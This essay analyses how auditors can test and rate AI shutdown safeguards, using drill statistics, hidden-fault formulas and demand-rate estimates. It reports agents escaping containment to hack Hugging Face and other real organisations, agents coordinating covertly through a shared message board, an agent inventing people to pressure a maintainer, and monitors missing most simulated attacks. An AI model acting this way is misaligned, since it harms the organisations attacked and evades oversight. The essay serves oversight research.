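Few laws make companies demonstrate that their emergency safeguards would work when needed. Some of the most detailed public evidence comes from OpenAI's accounts of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test of the hacking skills of OpenAI's agents.

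### Noticing trouble and deciding to stop

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on the tests that led to the incident. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI used hindsight from its investigation to improve its monitoring for these particular behaviours. If the current monitors include those improvements, their success on the July incident is weak evidence that they would catch a different one.

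Planting misbehaviour to see whether the safeguard catches it is a better test. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitoring never caught 20 of them and caught 8 every time. It must have caught the other 12 between one and nine times each, so it missed between 53% and 77% of all attempts. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so real misbehaviour could be easier or harder to spot.

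Detecting a problem isn't enough if the person alerted makes the wrong decision. On 27 June, two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to the hacking test and saw that agents were using a shared software store as a message board, according to OpenAI's technical report. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the test. Paging them earlier would not have helped if they had given the same advice.

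*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule OpenAI has since set for this decision. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Pausing when unsure seems the right default. But an hour could pass before anyone issues a command, and Carlucci and colleagues question whether even a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough given how fast agents act.

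The auditor should also check which work the monitors cover on the day of the audit. OpenAI requires them whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation, and whenever its Astra models use tools for any purpose. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, so managers have a reason to narrow the coverage.

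The 30-minute rule depends on somebody answering the page. OpenAI told two House Democrats in a letter that its engineers are developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI developing automated shutdown capabilities for AI systems*. Casar (2026), a Texas congressman who had demanded information about the incident, dates the letter to 31 August. Five days earlier, OpenAI had described fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems as its end goal. It was also working on a way to end tests automatically if paged staff don't respond within a short time. Automation would remove two steps that depend on people, but it would probably also stop more healthy work by mistake. Until these tools are in use, an auditor should include a drill in which the first person paged doesn't answer.

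It is hard to tell from outside a company who has the authority to pause or restrict an AI system. Carlucci and colleagues modelled a typical AI developer from published policies and regulations and found that one role could widen a deployment, but nobody was named as having the power to narrow it or to pause or restrict a system. They stress that companies may have given people this power without disclosing it. OpenAI says it is writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. In a similar letter to Anthropic, Casar says the company still has to answer questions about its rules for escalating incidents to its leadership.

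Even someone with clear authority may not know when to use it. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. An auditor can test this easily by describing the same incident to each on-call engineer separately and asking whether they would stop the system and whose permission they would need. If the answers differ, the company has a problem that testing the stop command would not reveal.

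### Carrying out the stop

The command is the easiest link to test, but the test is reliable only if the person who would give the command in an emergency runs it. An administrator with full permissions will not notice that the night engineer's permission has lapsed.

Reach is harder because powerful AI systems run on many machines, and Axios notes that they have no single off switch. Axios describes a product from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, that can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the order to halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but an auditor would want an independent test of that claim. OpenAI is developing tools to halt tests across the company by type of work, type of agent or task, which its staff presumably could not easily do in July.

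To test a safeguard's reach, the auditor needs to know where agents could be running and what they could access. Anthropic did not tell Congress which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach, according to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). A capable system may also interfere with its own shutdown, so testing the safeguard on cooperative agents gives little evidence of whether it would work on uncooperative ones.

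To confirm that a shutdown worked, the company needs a source of information other than the shutdown tool. If the tool reports that it has stopped all 940 copies it tracks, but the cloud provider is billing for 1,000, 60 copies may still be running.

OpenAI's restart in July shows why the last link needs its own evidence. After a second alarm on 5 July, staff took the shared software store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the known weaknesses. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet again through a different weakness. Casar wrote that OpenAI let its tests continue after both alarms. On OpenAI's account, that fits the June alarm, but in July it looks more like OpenAI stopped the tests and restarted them too soon. The leaders responsible for the response had not understood what the message board meant.

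The company that wants to resume work usually also decides whether resuming is safe. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that in October 2026, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to keep a later pause in place until independent oversight exists. An auditor could ask for less, such as approval of the restart by someone who isn't responsible for the delayed project.

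### What a run of clean drills proves

Suppose a company has run 20 shutdown drills without a failure. If the true chance of failure is q and the drills are independent, the probability of n clean drills in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which a clean run this long would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 20 clean drills, the 95% upper confidence bound on the path's failure rate is 13.9%, so it could still fail about one time in seven. The approximation 3/n, where n is the number of clean drills, gives 15%. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the path failed one time in twenty, the company would still have a 36% chance of 20 clean drills.

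The bound is a cautious limit rather than a best estimate. An auditor who considered every value of q equally likely before the drills would expect q to be 1/(n + 2) afterwards, or about 4.5%. That estimate is better for calculating expected harm, while the bound is better for deciding whether a company has proved its claim. If one of the 20 drills had failed, the upper bound would rise to 21.6%. The auditor therefore needs the complete log of drills, because a company could otherwise report only its successes.

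IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic protective systems, assigns low-demand functions a safety integrity level based on their average q. The last column, calculated from the formula above, gives the number of clean, independent tests needed to show with 95% confidence that q is below each level's upper limit.

| Safety integrity level | Average q | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
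| 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | 29 |
| 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | 299 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | 2,995 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | 29,956 |

Twenty drills without a failure are too few to support even the lowest level. A company that held a drill every week would need almost six years without a failure to support level 2. Engineers normally calculate q from component failure data instead, and the standard also sets requirements for how they design the system. No comparable data exist on whether a night engineer would halt a profitable service.

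Testing the links separately helps, but the combined bound stays high if one link has had few tests. A company could automate tests of the command and collect 299 clean results, which would put that link's q below 1%. With only 20 clean drills of the human decision, though, the bound for the two links together would still be about 15%. Confidence in that total is at least 90%, since each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong. Thousands more tests of the command could lower the total by at most one percentage point, so the company should run more drills of the decision instead.

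The drills also have to be independent, and often they aren't. Twenty drills in one afternoon, with the same engineer and the same permissions, provide little more evidence than one. Anthropic's monitoring trials had a similar problem. For 28 of the 40 attacks, all ten trials gave the same result, so the repeats added little information about how the monitors would handle a new attack.

### Faults that stay hidden between tests

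A shutdown path can pass a drill in January and break in February without anyone noticing. Suppose hidden faults arise at a rate of λ per year and the company tests the path every T years. The chance that a fault arises between two tests is about λT, as long as this is small. On average the fault arises halfway through the interval and lasts for the other half, so the share of time when the path is broken is

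average q ≈ λT/2

If a fault arises once every five years, λ is 0.2. Average q is then about 0.1 with a yearly test and 0.025 with a quarterly test. A monthly test would lower it to about 0.008, which is within the range for level 2 if the path has no other faults. Although average q is about 0.1 with yearly tests, the chance that the path is broken rises from close to zero just after a test to about 18% just before the next one.

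The formula assumes that every test finds every fault and that someone repairs it immediately. Suppose the monthly test covers only the command and finds 60% of faults, and a full drill once a year finds the rest. Average q is then 0.2 × (0.6 × 1/24 + 0.4 × 1/2), or 0.045, more than five times the 0.008 that the formula gives for monthly testing. Most of the 0.045 comes from faults the monthly test can't detect.

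An auditor can estimate λ from records of changes to permissions, cloud accounts and software. If the path depends on details that change often, testing it after each change is usually more useful than waiting for a fixed date.

### When the emergency disables the safeguard

Drills take place on ordinary days, and an emergency may change the conditions that made them succeed. For example, a mine's lifeline is harder to find in smoke than during a drill in clear air.

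Suppose the shutdown command needs the company's login service. On an ordinary day the path fails 2% of the time, but 30% of emergencies also knock out the login service, and the command can't work without it. Then

q in an emergency = 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.02 = 0.314

The company would still have a 67% chance of passing 20 drills in a row. The arithmetic behind the 14% bound would then be correct, but the bound would be wrong by more than half because the drills measured a different q.

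OpenAI's agents caused this kind of disruption in early July, when their heavy activity made the shared software store unavailable. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that its shutdown tools relied on the store, but an auditor should look for such dependencies. The same outage could disable several safeguards at once, which matters if the company counts one as a backup for another. CERN's ATLAS detector avoids one such dependency because, as Sakharov describes, its separate safety system can act without the everyday controls.

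Late detection can also raise q. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may not work if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. A drill with an early alarm tests only the easier case, so in some drills the alarm should come after the simulated agents have spread to more machines.

To make a drill realistic, the auditor could ask the company to run it with the login service switched off, the network congested and the usual engineer away, since any of these could happen in an emergency. Stopping the whole service for a drill may harm customers, but the company could stop one region at a time and cover every region within a year. The staff shouldn't know the date in advance, but someone must be ready to call off the drill if a real incident starts.

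### How readiness decays between emergencies

MSHA, the agency that cites operators for bad lifelines, also responds to mine emergencies. The Labor Department's inspector general audited its preparations in *Despite Past Success, MSHA’s Mine Emergency Response Preparedness Hampered by Persistent Issues* (2026). MSHA had not updated its headquarters guidance for major emergencies since 2010, the year of the last mine disaster, in which 29 miners died. The guidance referred to districts that no longer existed and listed only three of the five places where MSHA kept rescue equipment. MSHA corrected it in January 2025, during the audit.

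Suppose a detail in the guidance, such as a storage location, goes out of date once every ten years on average, and checks are 15 years apart. The exact hidden-fault formula, 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT), gives a 48% chance that the detail is wrong at a random time between checks. The approximation λT/2 gives 75%, but λT is too large here for it to be accurate. By the end of the 15 years, the chance that the detail is wrong is 78%.

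MSHA's field teams seem to have stayed better prepared. State agencies and unions generally described them as well trained and well equipped, and MSHA staff said its emergency unit had been deployed 12 times in the six years the audit covered. None of those emergencies was large enough to need the full headquarters response. Some members of the headquarters team had never taken part in an exercise for an emergency that large, and there was confusion within MSHA about who belonged to the team. An AI company could have the same gap if its engineers often stop single misbehaving agents but its executives have never practised halting the whole service.

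Reviewing the plans on paper didn't catch the problems. MSHA policy required a yearly review of each district's emergency plan, and headquarters staff had checked the plans. Yet no plan identified who could brief the families and the press, and the agency took four months to hand the plans over because it was still updating them. DOL OIG thought exercises for the whole headquarters team would probably have exposed the errors in the guidance sooner. MSHA officials said the emergency unit discussed its performance after each response, but the unit didn't write down what it learned. A review of the 2007 Crandall Canyon disaster had already found out-of-date guidance and poorly trained staff, and MSHA let both problems return.

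The audit also found that one rescue station had no truck for analysing the air in a mine, another had no mobile gas laboratory, and a third had no satellite communications trailer. Another station could send the missing equipment, unless a second emergency needed it. That happened at the Sago mine in 2006, when the gas-analysis truck was already in use elsewhere. MSHA had to bring in laboratory equipment that was not designed to be moved, and setting it up took about six hours. An AI company that relies on one small team to shut down its agents should run a drill in which a second alarm arrives while the team is still handling the first.

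## Estimating how often the safeguard will be needed

Drills help an auditor estimate how often a shutdown path fails, but they don't show how often the company will need it in a real emergency, because the company schedules the drills itself. Base-rate weighting requires this second frequency, called the demand rate d. Engineers at fuel depots and chemical plants routinely estimate demand rates. For AI agents that break out of their bounds, much of the public evidence dates from the summer of 2026, and two of the rates estimated from it differ by a factor of about 1,900.

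### A petrol tank, step by step

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is a simplified way to calculate how often an accident will get past every safeguard. After the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, investigators recommended that the industry assess its protective systems by commonly agreed methods, according to *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* works through an example for one petrol tank at an imaginary depot, with figures "for illustration only".

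The analyst starts with initiating events, the mistakes and breakdowns that would overfill the tank if nothing stopped them. The depot fills the tank once a week. The operator miscalculates how much room is left in one fill out of 100, and later checks miss one in ten of these mistakes, which gives 52 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.052 potential overfills a year. Operators can also send this tank petrol meant for one of its two neighbours, which adds 0.0052 a year. The tank's gauge fails unnoticed 0.0006 times a year.

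The next layer of protection is the gauge's alarms, which go off as the level rises. The alarms and the operator's response together fail 10% of the time. The layer after that is a separate float switch, which sounds another alarm 40 minutes before the tank overflows. Staff need at most 30 minutes to respond. This layer fails 1.7% of the time, mostly because nobody responds.

A layer gets credit only if it is independent. An alarm driven by the gauge can't detect a failure of the gauge, so it gets no credit in the last row of the table.

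| What starts the overfill | Times a year | Gauge alarms fail | Separate alarm fails | Overfills a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator miscalculates the room left | 0.052 | 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.000088 |
| Operator fills the wrong tank | 0.0052 | 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.000009 |
| Gauge fails | 0.0006 | 1 | 0.017 | 0.000010 |
| Total | 0.0578 | | | 0.000107 |

Gauge failures make up 1% of the initiating events but nearly 10% of the overfills, because a gauge failure also disables a layer of protection.

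Most overfills would not kill anyone. In the example, staff fail to notice the spill in time with probability 0.4, and the vapour ignites with probability 0.3. Suppose people are close enough to die half the time, and the company will tolerate one fatal fire in a million years (both figures are invented). Fatal fires would then occur at a rate of 0.000107 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or about 0.0000064 a year. That is more than six times the tolerable rate, so the company needs another layer that fails no more than about 15% of the time.

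The same arithmetic gives d for a single safeguard. The separate alarm is needed whenever an overfill starts and gets past the gauge alarms, which happens 0.0063 times a year, or once in about 158 years. If that alarm were dead, fatal fires would be 59 times as likely, at about one in 2,600 years. An inspector rating the dead alarm by base rate would use that figure.

The example has weaknesses that are partly acknowledged in its text. Both layers depend on operators in the same control room, so a single distraction could defeat both. LOPA also counts only accidents that someone has thought to list. Before Buncefield, the industry did not consider a vapour cloud explosion likely at a fuel depot.

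To estimate how often a shutdown path will be needed each year, an auditor would multiply the number of agent runs per year (a run is one attempt by an agent at one task) by the chance that a run goes out of bounds, and by the chance that the network limits and monitors fail to deal with it. The company knows how many runs it makes. The chance per run has to be estimated from experience, and three organisations published some of theirs in the summer of 2026.

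### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 worker processes on Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI's chronology of the incident doesn't give a total number of runs to compare these events with, so outsiders can't calculate a rate from it.

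The share of agents that joined the attack is a poor estimate of the chance that an agent attacks someone. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the unsanctioned message board and 700 of them, or 58%, had joined the attack, as Perez summarises their report. But the agents passed each other stolen credentials and working methods, so this was closer to one event with 700 participants. OpenAI had also asked the two groups to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That week was chosen because things went wrong, so it will overstate the usual rate.

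Even the number of events is debatable. On 8 May, an agent tried to get online by attacking the shared software store, but failed. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet that way. On 26 June they gained administrator access to the store, and on 8 July they got online again. An auditor could count one emergency, the break-in at Hugging Face, or four occasions on which agents got past a control. The failed attempt in May also placed a demand on containment, but not obviously on the shutdown path, so the two safeguards have different demand rates.

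The incident is a poor guide to ordinary use because OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that it uses in its products, and because the model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that it did not plan to release. However, the agent that attacked the store on 8 May was in training, and its task was to complete a spreadsheet using files it could not reach. Agents can evidently start looking for a way out even when their task doesn't involve hacking.

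### Anthropic's 141,006 runs

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents where Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' systems. The incidents involved six runs, four of them against the same organisation. The rate was therefore about one run in 23,500, or one incident per 47,000 runs.

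In each case, Anthropic had told the model to find a hidden piece of data by breaking into a simulated network, and had said the model had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company. One model extracted credentials and reached several hundred rows of a real company's data. Another published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so before the public registry removed it.

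Anthropic's usual filters and monitoring against misuse were off, and it says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked this behaviour. Anthropic also describes the 141,006 runs in the denominator as ones in which the model could have obtained internet access, but does not say how many had a live connection. If only a tenth did, the rate among connected runs was ten times the rate across all runs.

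### AISI's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs (8%), agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI catalogued 19 such actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press its maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

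AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. Some runs were also misconfigured, so the agent wrongly believed it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely this behaviour is in other settings. The ten runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on a public site and later agents used them.

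The shutdown path may have been needed only once, rather than ten times. The evaluation produced 19 actions and ten bad runs, but AISI's staff stopped all the runs in one shutdown, within an hour of a single alert.

| | Events | Out of | Why it is not a deployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | One break-in, or four breaches of controls | No total number of runs | Product safeguards off; unreleased prototype; hacking tests and training |
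| Anthropic | 3 incidents in 6 runs | 141,006 runs, an unknown number of them online | Misuse filters off; models told that they were offline |
| AISI | 10 runs with 19 actions | 122 runs | Internet on and filters off by design; one hard, sometimes misconfigured task |

AISI's rate per run is about 1,900 times Anthropic's. Part of the gap exists because AISI counted failed attempts, while Anthropic counted only successful break-ins. Internet access probably explains more of it, since all of AISI's agents had access and Anthropic's were supposed to have none.

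These accounts also show two ways in which agents differ from petrol tanks. First, agents at OpenAI and AISI left behind methods that later agents used, so the first success made the next more likely, whereas one tank operator's miscalculation does not teach another operator to make the same mistake. Second, agents keep trying, and one of Anthropic's models scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it broke into one. If one system in 10,000 has some weakness, a scan of 9,000 has about a 59% chance of including at least one such system, so a failure probability measured against a single attempt would be far too low.

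### What a collection of incidents can show

Perez used a larger collection, the AI Incident Database, which is a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms from AI. The May 2026 copy held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. He set aside 80 to develop his questions and had two language models from rival companies, Claude and Codex, code the other 1,400 separately. For each incident, they recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible.

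He dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213. In 972 of them, or 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. Withdrawing a product after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. Of the other 241 systems, companies withdrew 76 of their own, and technical cut-offs inside the system stopped only 32. Regulators, courts, and platform or cloud companies stopped the rest.

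For 80% of the retained incidents, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on feasibility for only 60%. Perez settled disagreements by rules that he had mostly fixed in advance, and decided some cases himself. He also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five. If he had resolved the contested cases the other way, the share of incidents without a stop would have risen from 80% to about 86%, so the 80% figure describes this database fairly well.

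The database records harms but not how many systems were running or for how long, so its incident count is not an estimate of d. Ten times as many recorded incidents could mean that AI had become more dangerous, that more people were using it, or that journalists had become more interested in it.

The 80% isn't an estimate of q either, although it resembles one. In 632 of the 972 cases, Perez found that a stop was possible but that either the technology or the legal authority was missing, so there was no working safeguard to fail. The database also misses successes that attract little attention. Suppose safeguards face 1,000 emergencies and stop 900 in time. If 5% of the successes and 80% of the failures reach the database, it will hold 45 successes and 80 failures. Failures would make up 64% of the recorded cases, even though the true failure rate was 10%.

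The study is better evidence of what can happen. Perez counted 120 incidents with agentic systems, in which he included self-driving cars and patrol robots, and two in which a system resisted an attempt to stop it. These are minimum counts of reported cases and may contain coding errors. Where an agentic system could have been stopped but wasn't, technology was missing in 30 cases and legal authority in five. An auditor can use such cases to build the list of initiating events that LOPA requires. The list would still have gaps because Perez's copy of the database predates the July incidents.

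### Runs, deployments and years

To turn past events into a rate, an auditor has to choose a reference class, the group of past cases that the audited company is assumed to resemble. The table estimates how often a company's agents will break into an outside organisation if it makes 10,000 test runs a year in five deployments, each a setup with its own permissions and network rules. Anthropic doesn't say how many deployments it used, so the figure of 300 is invented. The developer-year rows count OpenAI's one incident and Anthropic's three.

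| Reference class | Past incidents | Expected per year at this company |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's runs | 3 in 141,006 | 0.21 |
| Anthropic's deployments | 3 in 300 | 0.05 |
| Nine leading developers, February 2025 to July 2026 | 4 in 13.5 developer-years | 0.30 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, January to July 2026 | 4 in about 1.2 developer-years | 3.4 |

The highest estimate is almost 70 times the lowest. The estimates also respond differently to change. If the company doubles its runs without adding deployments, the estimate based on runs doubles and the others stay the same.

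The right reference class depends on what causes the failures. Runs would be the natural unit if each agent independently had a small chance of misbehaving. But four of Anthropic's six bad runs came from one setup, in which the imaginary target shared its name with a real company's website. Another thousand runs of that setup would mostly have repeated the same fault. Deployments are therefore probably the best unit for gaps in containment, although Anthropic has not published the number of deployments, which an auditor would need.

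A shutdown path usually serves many deployments, and managers' decisions about monitoring affect all of them, so developer-years make more sense as the unit. But the reference class of developers is tiny, and the auditor has to decide how to treat companies that have disclosed nothing. Counting all nine developers assumes that the seven silent ones had no incidents, while the rate is inflated if the auditor counts only the two that disclosed incidents, because they were selected for having had them.

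### Newer models and missed incidents

An average over past models can be a poor guide to the next one. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of AISI's ten bad runs, and 21% of its 43 runs were bad. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had one bad run in 35. The other five models had none in 44, although by the zero-failure bound from the previous section their rate could still be as high as 6.6%. A company that uses Mythos 5 would understate its risk if it relied on the 8% average across all seven models. AISI says it had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

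The estimated rate also depends on the period measured. Anthropic began running hacking tests in February 2025, but its earliest incidents date to April 2026. If the runs it reviewed were spread evenly over the 18 months from February 2025 through July 2026, about 31,000 of them fell between April and July 2026, and the incident rate in those months was 4.5 times the overall average.

More capable models won't necessarily need the safeguard more often. Of the three models in Anthropic's incidents, only the newest stopped once it realised its target was real. Better training could offset some of the effect of added skill, though Anthropic warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

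Under-reporting lowers every estimate. On 22 July 2026, Anthropic would have put its number of break-ins at zero. It found all three within two days of starting to look, and neither of the two victims it managed to reach had noticed the break-in. Around late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet, two months before the company disclosed anything.

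If an organisation detects a fraction p of its incidents, the true number is about the observed number divided by p. Anthropic's monitoring missed between 53% and 77% of the simulated attacks described in the previous section. If a review missed the same share of incidents, its count would have to be multiplied by 2.1 to 4.3. A search of old transcripts may do better than live monitoring, but nobody has published its miss rate.

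Companies know of some incidents that never become public. Somani and colleagues recommend a shared definition of loss of control and suggest that governments consider mandatory reporting. Without these measures, one company's count can't be added to another's. Perez notes that the reporting laws in California, New York and the EU don't provide for a public register. A regulator may therefore soon be able to estimate d better than an independent auditor can.

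### A low and a high estimate from the same six runs

Suppose the auditor of the company with 10,000 test runs a year relies only on Anthropic's review. A demand is now a run, or a group of linked runs, that attacks a real organisation and that someone ought to stop. The auditor doesn't yet know how many of the company's own runs can reach the internet.

| Choice | Low estimate | High estimate | Effect on d |
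|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a demand | Each of 3 incidents | Each of 6 runs | × 2 |
| Anthropic's runs with live internet access | All of them | One in ten | × 10 |
| The company's runs with live internet access | One in ten | All of them | × 10 |
| Period that resembles next year | February 2025 to July 2026 | April to July 2026 | × 4.5 |
| Incidents that the review missed | None | Half | × 2 |
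| Demands per year | 0.021 | 38 | × 1,800 |

The low estimate is one demand in 47 years, and the high estimate is about one every ten days, or 38 a year. A careful auditor could defend any single choice in either column, though it would be odd to choose all the low values or all the high ones. The high estimate is not an upper limit, since AISI's rate of 8% would give the same company about 820 bad runs a year.

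### The case for using a rough range

The highest estimate of d is 1,800 times the lowest, and a company could easily abuse so wide a range by quoting only the bottom. The range is still useful because even its lowest estimate is about twice a century, whereas "rare" meant about once a century in the risk grid discussed at the start. This counts against ticking "rare", the usual box. An auditor who ticks it without estimating d has still made an estimate, but hasn't shown how.

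It also shows which facts would help most. Using the company's network logs to count how many of its runs can reach the internet would cut the ratio from 1,800 to 180. If Anthropic published the same count for its own runs, the ratio would fall to 18. That is still a wide range, but the tank example depends on guesses too. The depot does have a reliable count of how often it does the risky thing, which AI auditors mostly lack.

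The estimate of d should count only emergencies about as harmful as the one it is multiplied by. Some organisations lost credentials and data in the incidents behind this range, but none of the incidents was nearly as harmful as the £1 billion failure in the earlier grid example, so multiplying 38 demands a year by £1 billion would make no sense. An auditor worried about a much larger emergency needs a separate and far lower d, for which these six runs provide hardly any evidence.

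For harms of the size that has occurred, the range is sometimes enough to decide what to do, whatever role likelihood should play in the rating. Suppose a failed stop costs £10 million more than a successful one, and keeping the shutdown path working costs £50,000 a year. The path is worth maintaining if the company expects to need it more than once in 200 years, and the low estimate is four times that rate. If maintenance cost £2 million a year, the break-even point would be once in five years, which is well inside the range, so the auditor should check the network logs before arguing about anything else. If every run had internet access, the low estimate would rise to 0.21 a year, just enough to justify the cost.

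## Choosing between presuming the emergency and using its likelihood

An auditor who has a rough range for d still has to decide whether to use it in the rating. That decision reverses the order of some lists of findings and does not affect others.

### When the presumption changes the ranking

Suppose an auditor makes three findings about one emergency, in which thousands of copies of an agent run out of control. The night engineer's permission to stop them has lapsed, the stop command doesn't reach one cloud account, and staff have no independent way to confirm that everything has stopped. The company expects this emergency once in 50 years, so d is 0.02. (These figures, like the others in the examples below, are invented.)

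| Finding | q | L (£ million) | Emergency presumed: q × L | Weighted by base rate: d × q × L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lapsed permission | 0.3 | 100 | 30 | 0.6 |
| Cloud account out of reach | 1 | 15 | 15 | 0.3 |
| No independent confirmation | 0.05 | 100 | 5 | 0.1 |

Each number in the last column is the number beside it multiplied by 0.02, so the order and ratios stay the same. An auditor comparing only these three findings therefore has no reason to argue about d, as long as every emergency requires all three safeguards. A backup that staff need only after another safeguard has failed, like the second alarm on the petrol tank, has a lower d.

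The order can reverse when the findings concern different emergencies. Suppose the company's agents wreck a customer's database once every two years, and restoring it fails one time in five. The company needs its company-wide shutdown path only once in 1,000 years, but the path fails half the time and the resulting loss is enormous.

| Finding | d | q | L (£ million) | Emergency presumed | Weighted by base rate |
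|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database restoration | 0.5 | 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Company-wide shutdown | 0.001 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 500 | 0.5 |

The shutdown finding scores 250 times as high as the database finding if raters presume both emergencies, but only half as high if they weight each finding by its emergency's base rate. This is because the shutdown defect does 250 times as much harm per emergency, while the database emergency happens 500 times as often.

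Presuming both emergencies gives the same ranking as assuming they are equally likely. An auditor who claims to have left likelihood out has therefore in effect made an assumption about it, and here that assumption is wrong by a factor of 500.

The base-rate ranking is also sensitive to the estimate of d. If the company needed the shutdown path once in 500 years instead of once in 1,000, the two findings would tie. Suppose the auditor knows only that d is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 a year, and considers each factor of ten equally likely. The middle value is still 1 in 1,000, but the mean is (0.01 − 0.0001) ÷ ln 100, or about 0.00215, because the high values pull the average up. The expected harm becomes £1.07 million a year, which puts the shutdown finding just above the database finding. An auditor who uses the middle value of a wide range will therefore understate the risk from a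 rare emergency.

### The case for leaving likelihood out

A severity rating determines how urgently a company must act, and that depends on more than the defect. For example, the size of the loss depends partly on how many copies of the agent are running, and nobody suggests leaving that out. The argument for leaving out the likelihood of an emergency is that a lapsed permission is the same defect whether emergencies are common or rare. The D.C. Circuit argued this way from the "nature" of the violation, but it was interpreting a statute, and no statute applies here.

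Sentelle wrote for the court that the likelihood of an emergency will "usually" have nothing to do with the violation, which leaves room for exceptions, and AI containment looks like one. A badly hung lifeline doesn't start fires, but a gap in containment can increase how often the shutdown path behind it is needed, because agents search for gaps in their limits. OpenAI's agents told each other about the ones they found. An auditor who refuses to consider likelihood would miss this effect.

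A second argument for leaving d out is that auditors can't estimate it. The range in the previous section was certainly wide, but leaving d out replaces a rough estimate with the hidden assumption that all emergencies are equally likely.

Reviewers can sometimes make a useful judgement without knowing how often an emergency would occur. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) in which Google DeepMind argued that one of its models was unable to scheme, or covertly work against its developer. DeepMind had not supplied an analysis of how rigorous the argument had to be, so the reviewers made their own, using three factors familiar to car engineers: how severe the harm would be, how much exposure to it there is, and how far people could control the situation.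 They judged severity high and controllability uncertain. Exposure depended on what "internal deployment" meant, and could be high if Google used the system throughout the company, in products such as Search and Android.

Exposure in this sense measures the opportunities for an emergency, while d is how often one occurs. But Google could settle most of the uncertainty by saying where it uses the system, and an auditor can ask for that even if nobody can calculate d.

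The worry about enforcement is stronger. When the first judge in the Cumberland case discounted for the likelihood of a fire, all four lifeline violations lost their S&S labels. Managers at an AI company, like mine operators, have an incentive to neglect equipment needed only in an emergency, such as a shutdown path. If the emergency comes once a century, a manager who stays in the job for five years has a 95% chance of leaving before it happens, so an audit finding may be the only consequence of neglect the manager ever faces.

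Discounting for the emergency's likelihood can still leave a substantial penalty. The dead shutdown path in the first section has an expected £1 billion loss once a century, so a fine equal to one year's expected harm would be £10 million. Discounting leaves a duty unenforced when the discounted figure falls below a threshold, as with the S&S label, or when the law caps the fine far below the expected harm.

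The last argument for the presumption is that a company unhappy with its rating will dispute the least certain number in it, which is usually d, and the permission may stay lapsed while the dispute continues. Commercial pressure makes this worse, because AI companies hire their own auditors. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI developers, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). An auditor who gives in can change d from once in ten years to once a century, and nobody will be able to prove the new figure wrong. Falsely reporting that a dead command works would be much riskier for the auditor.

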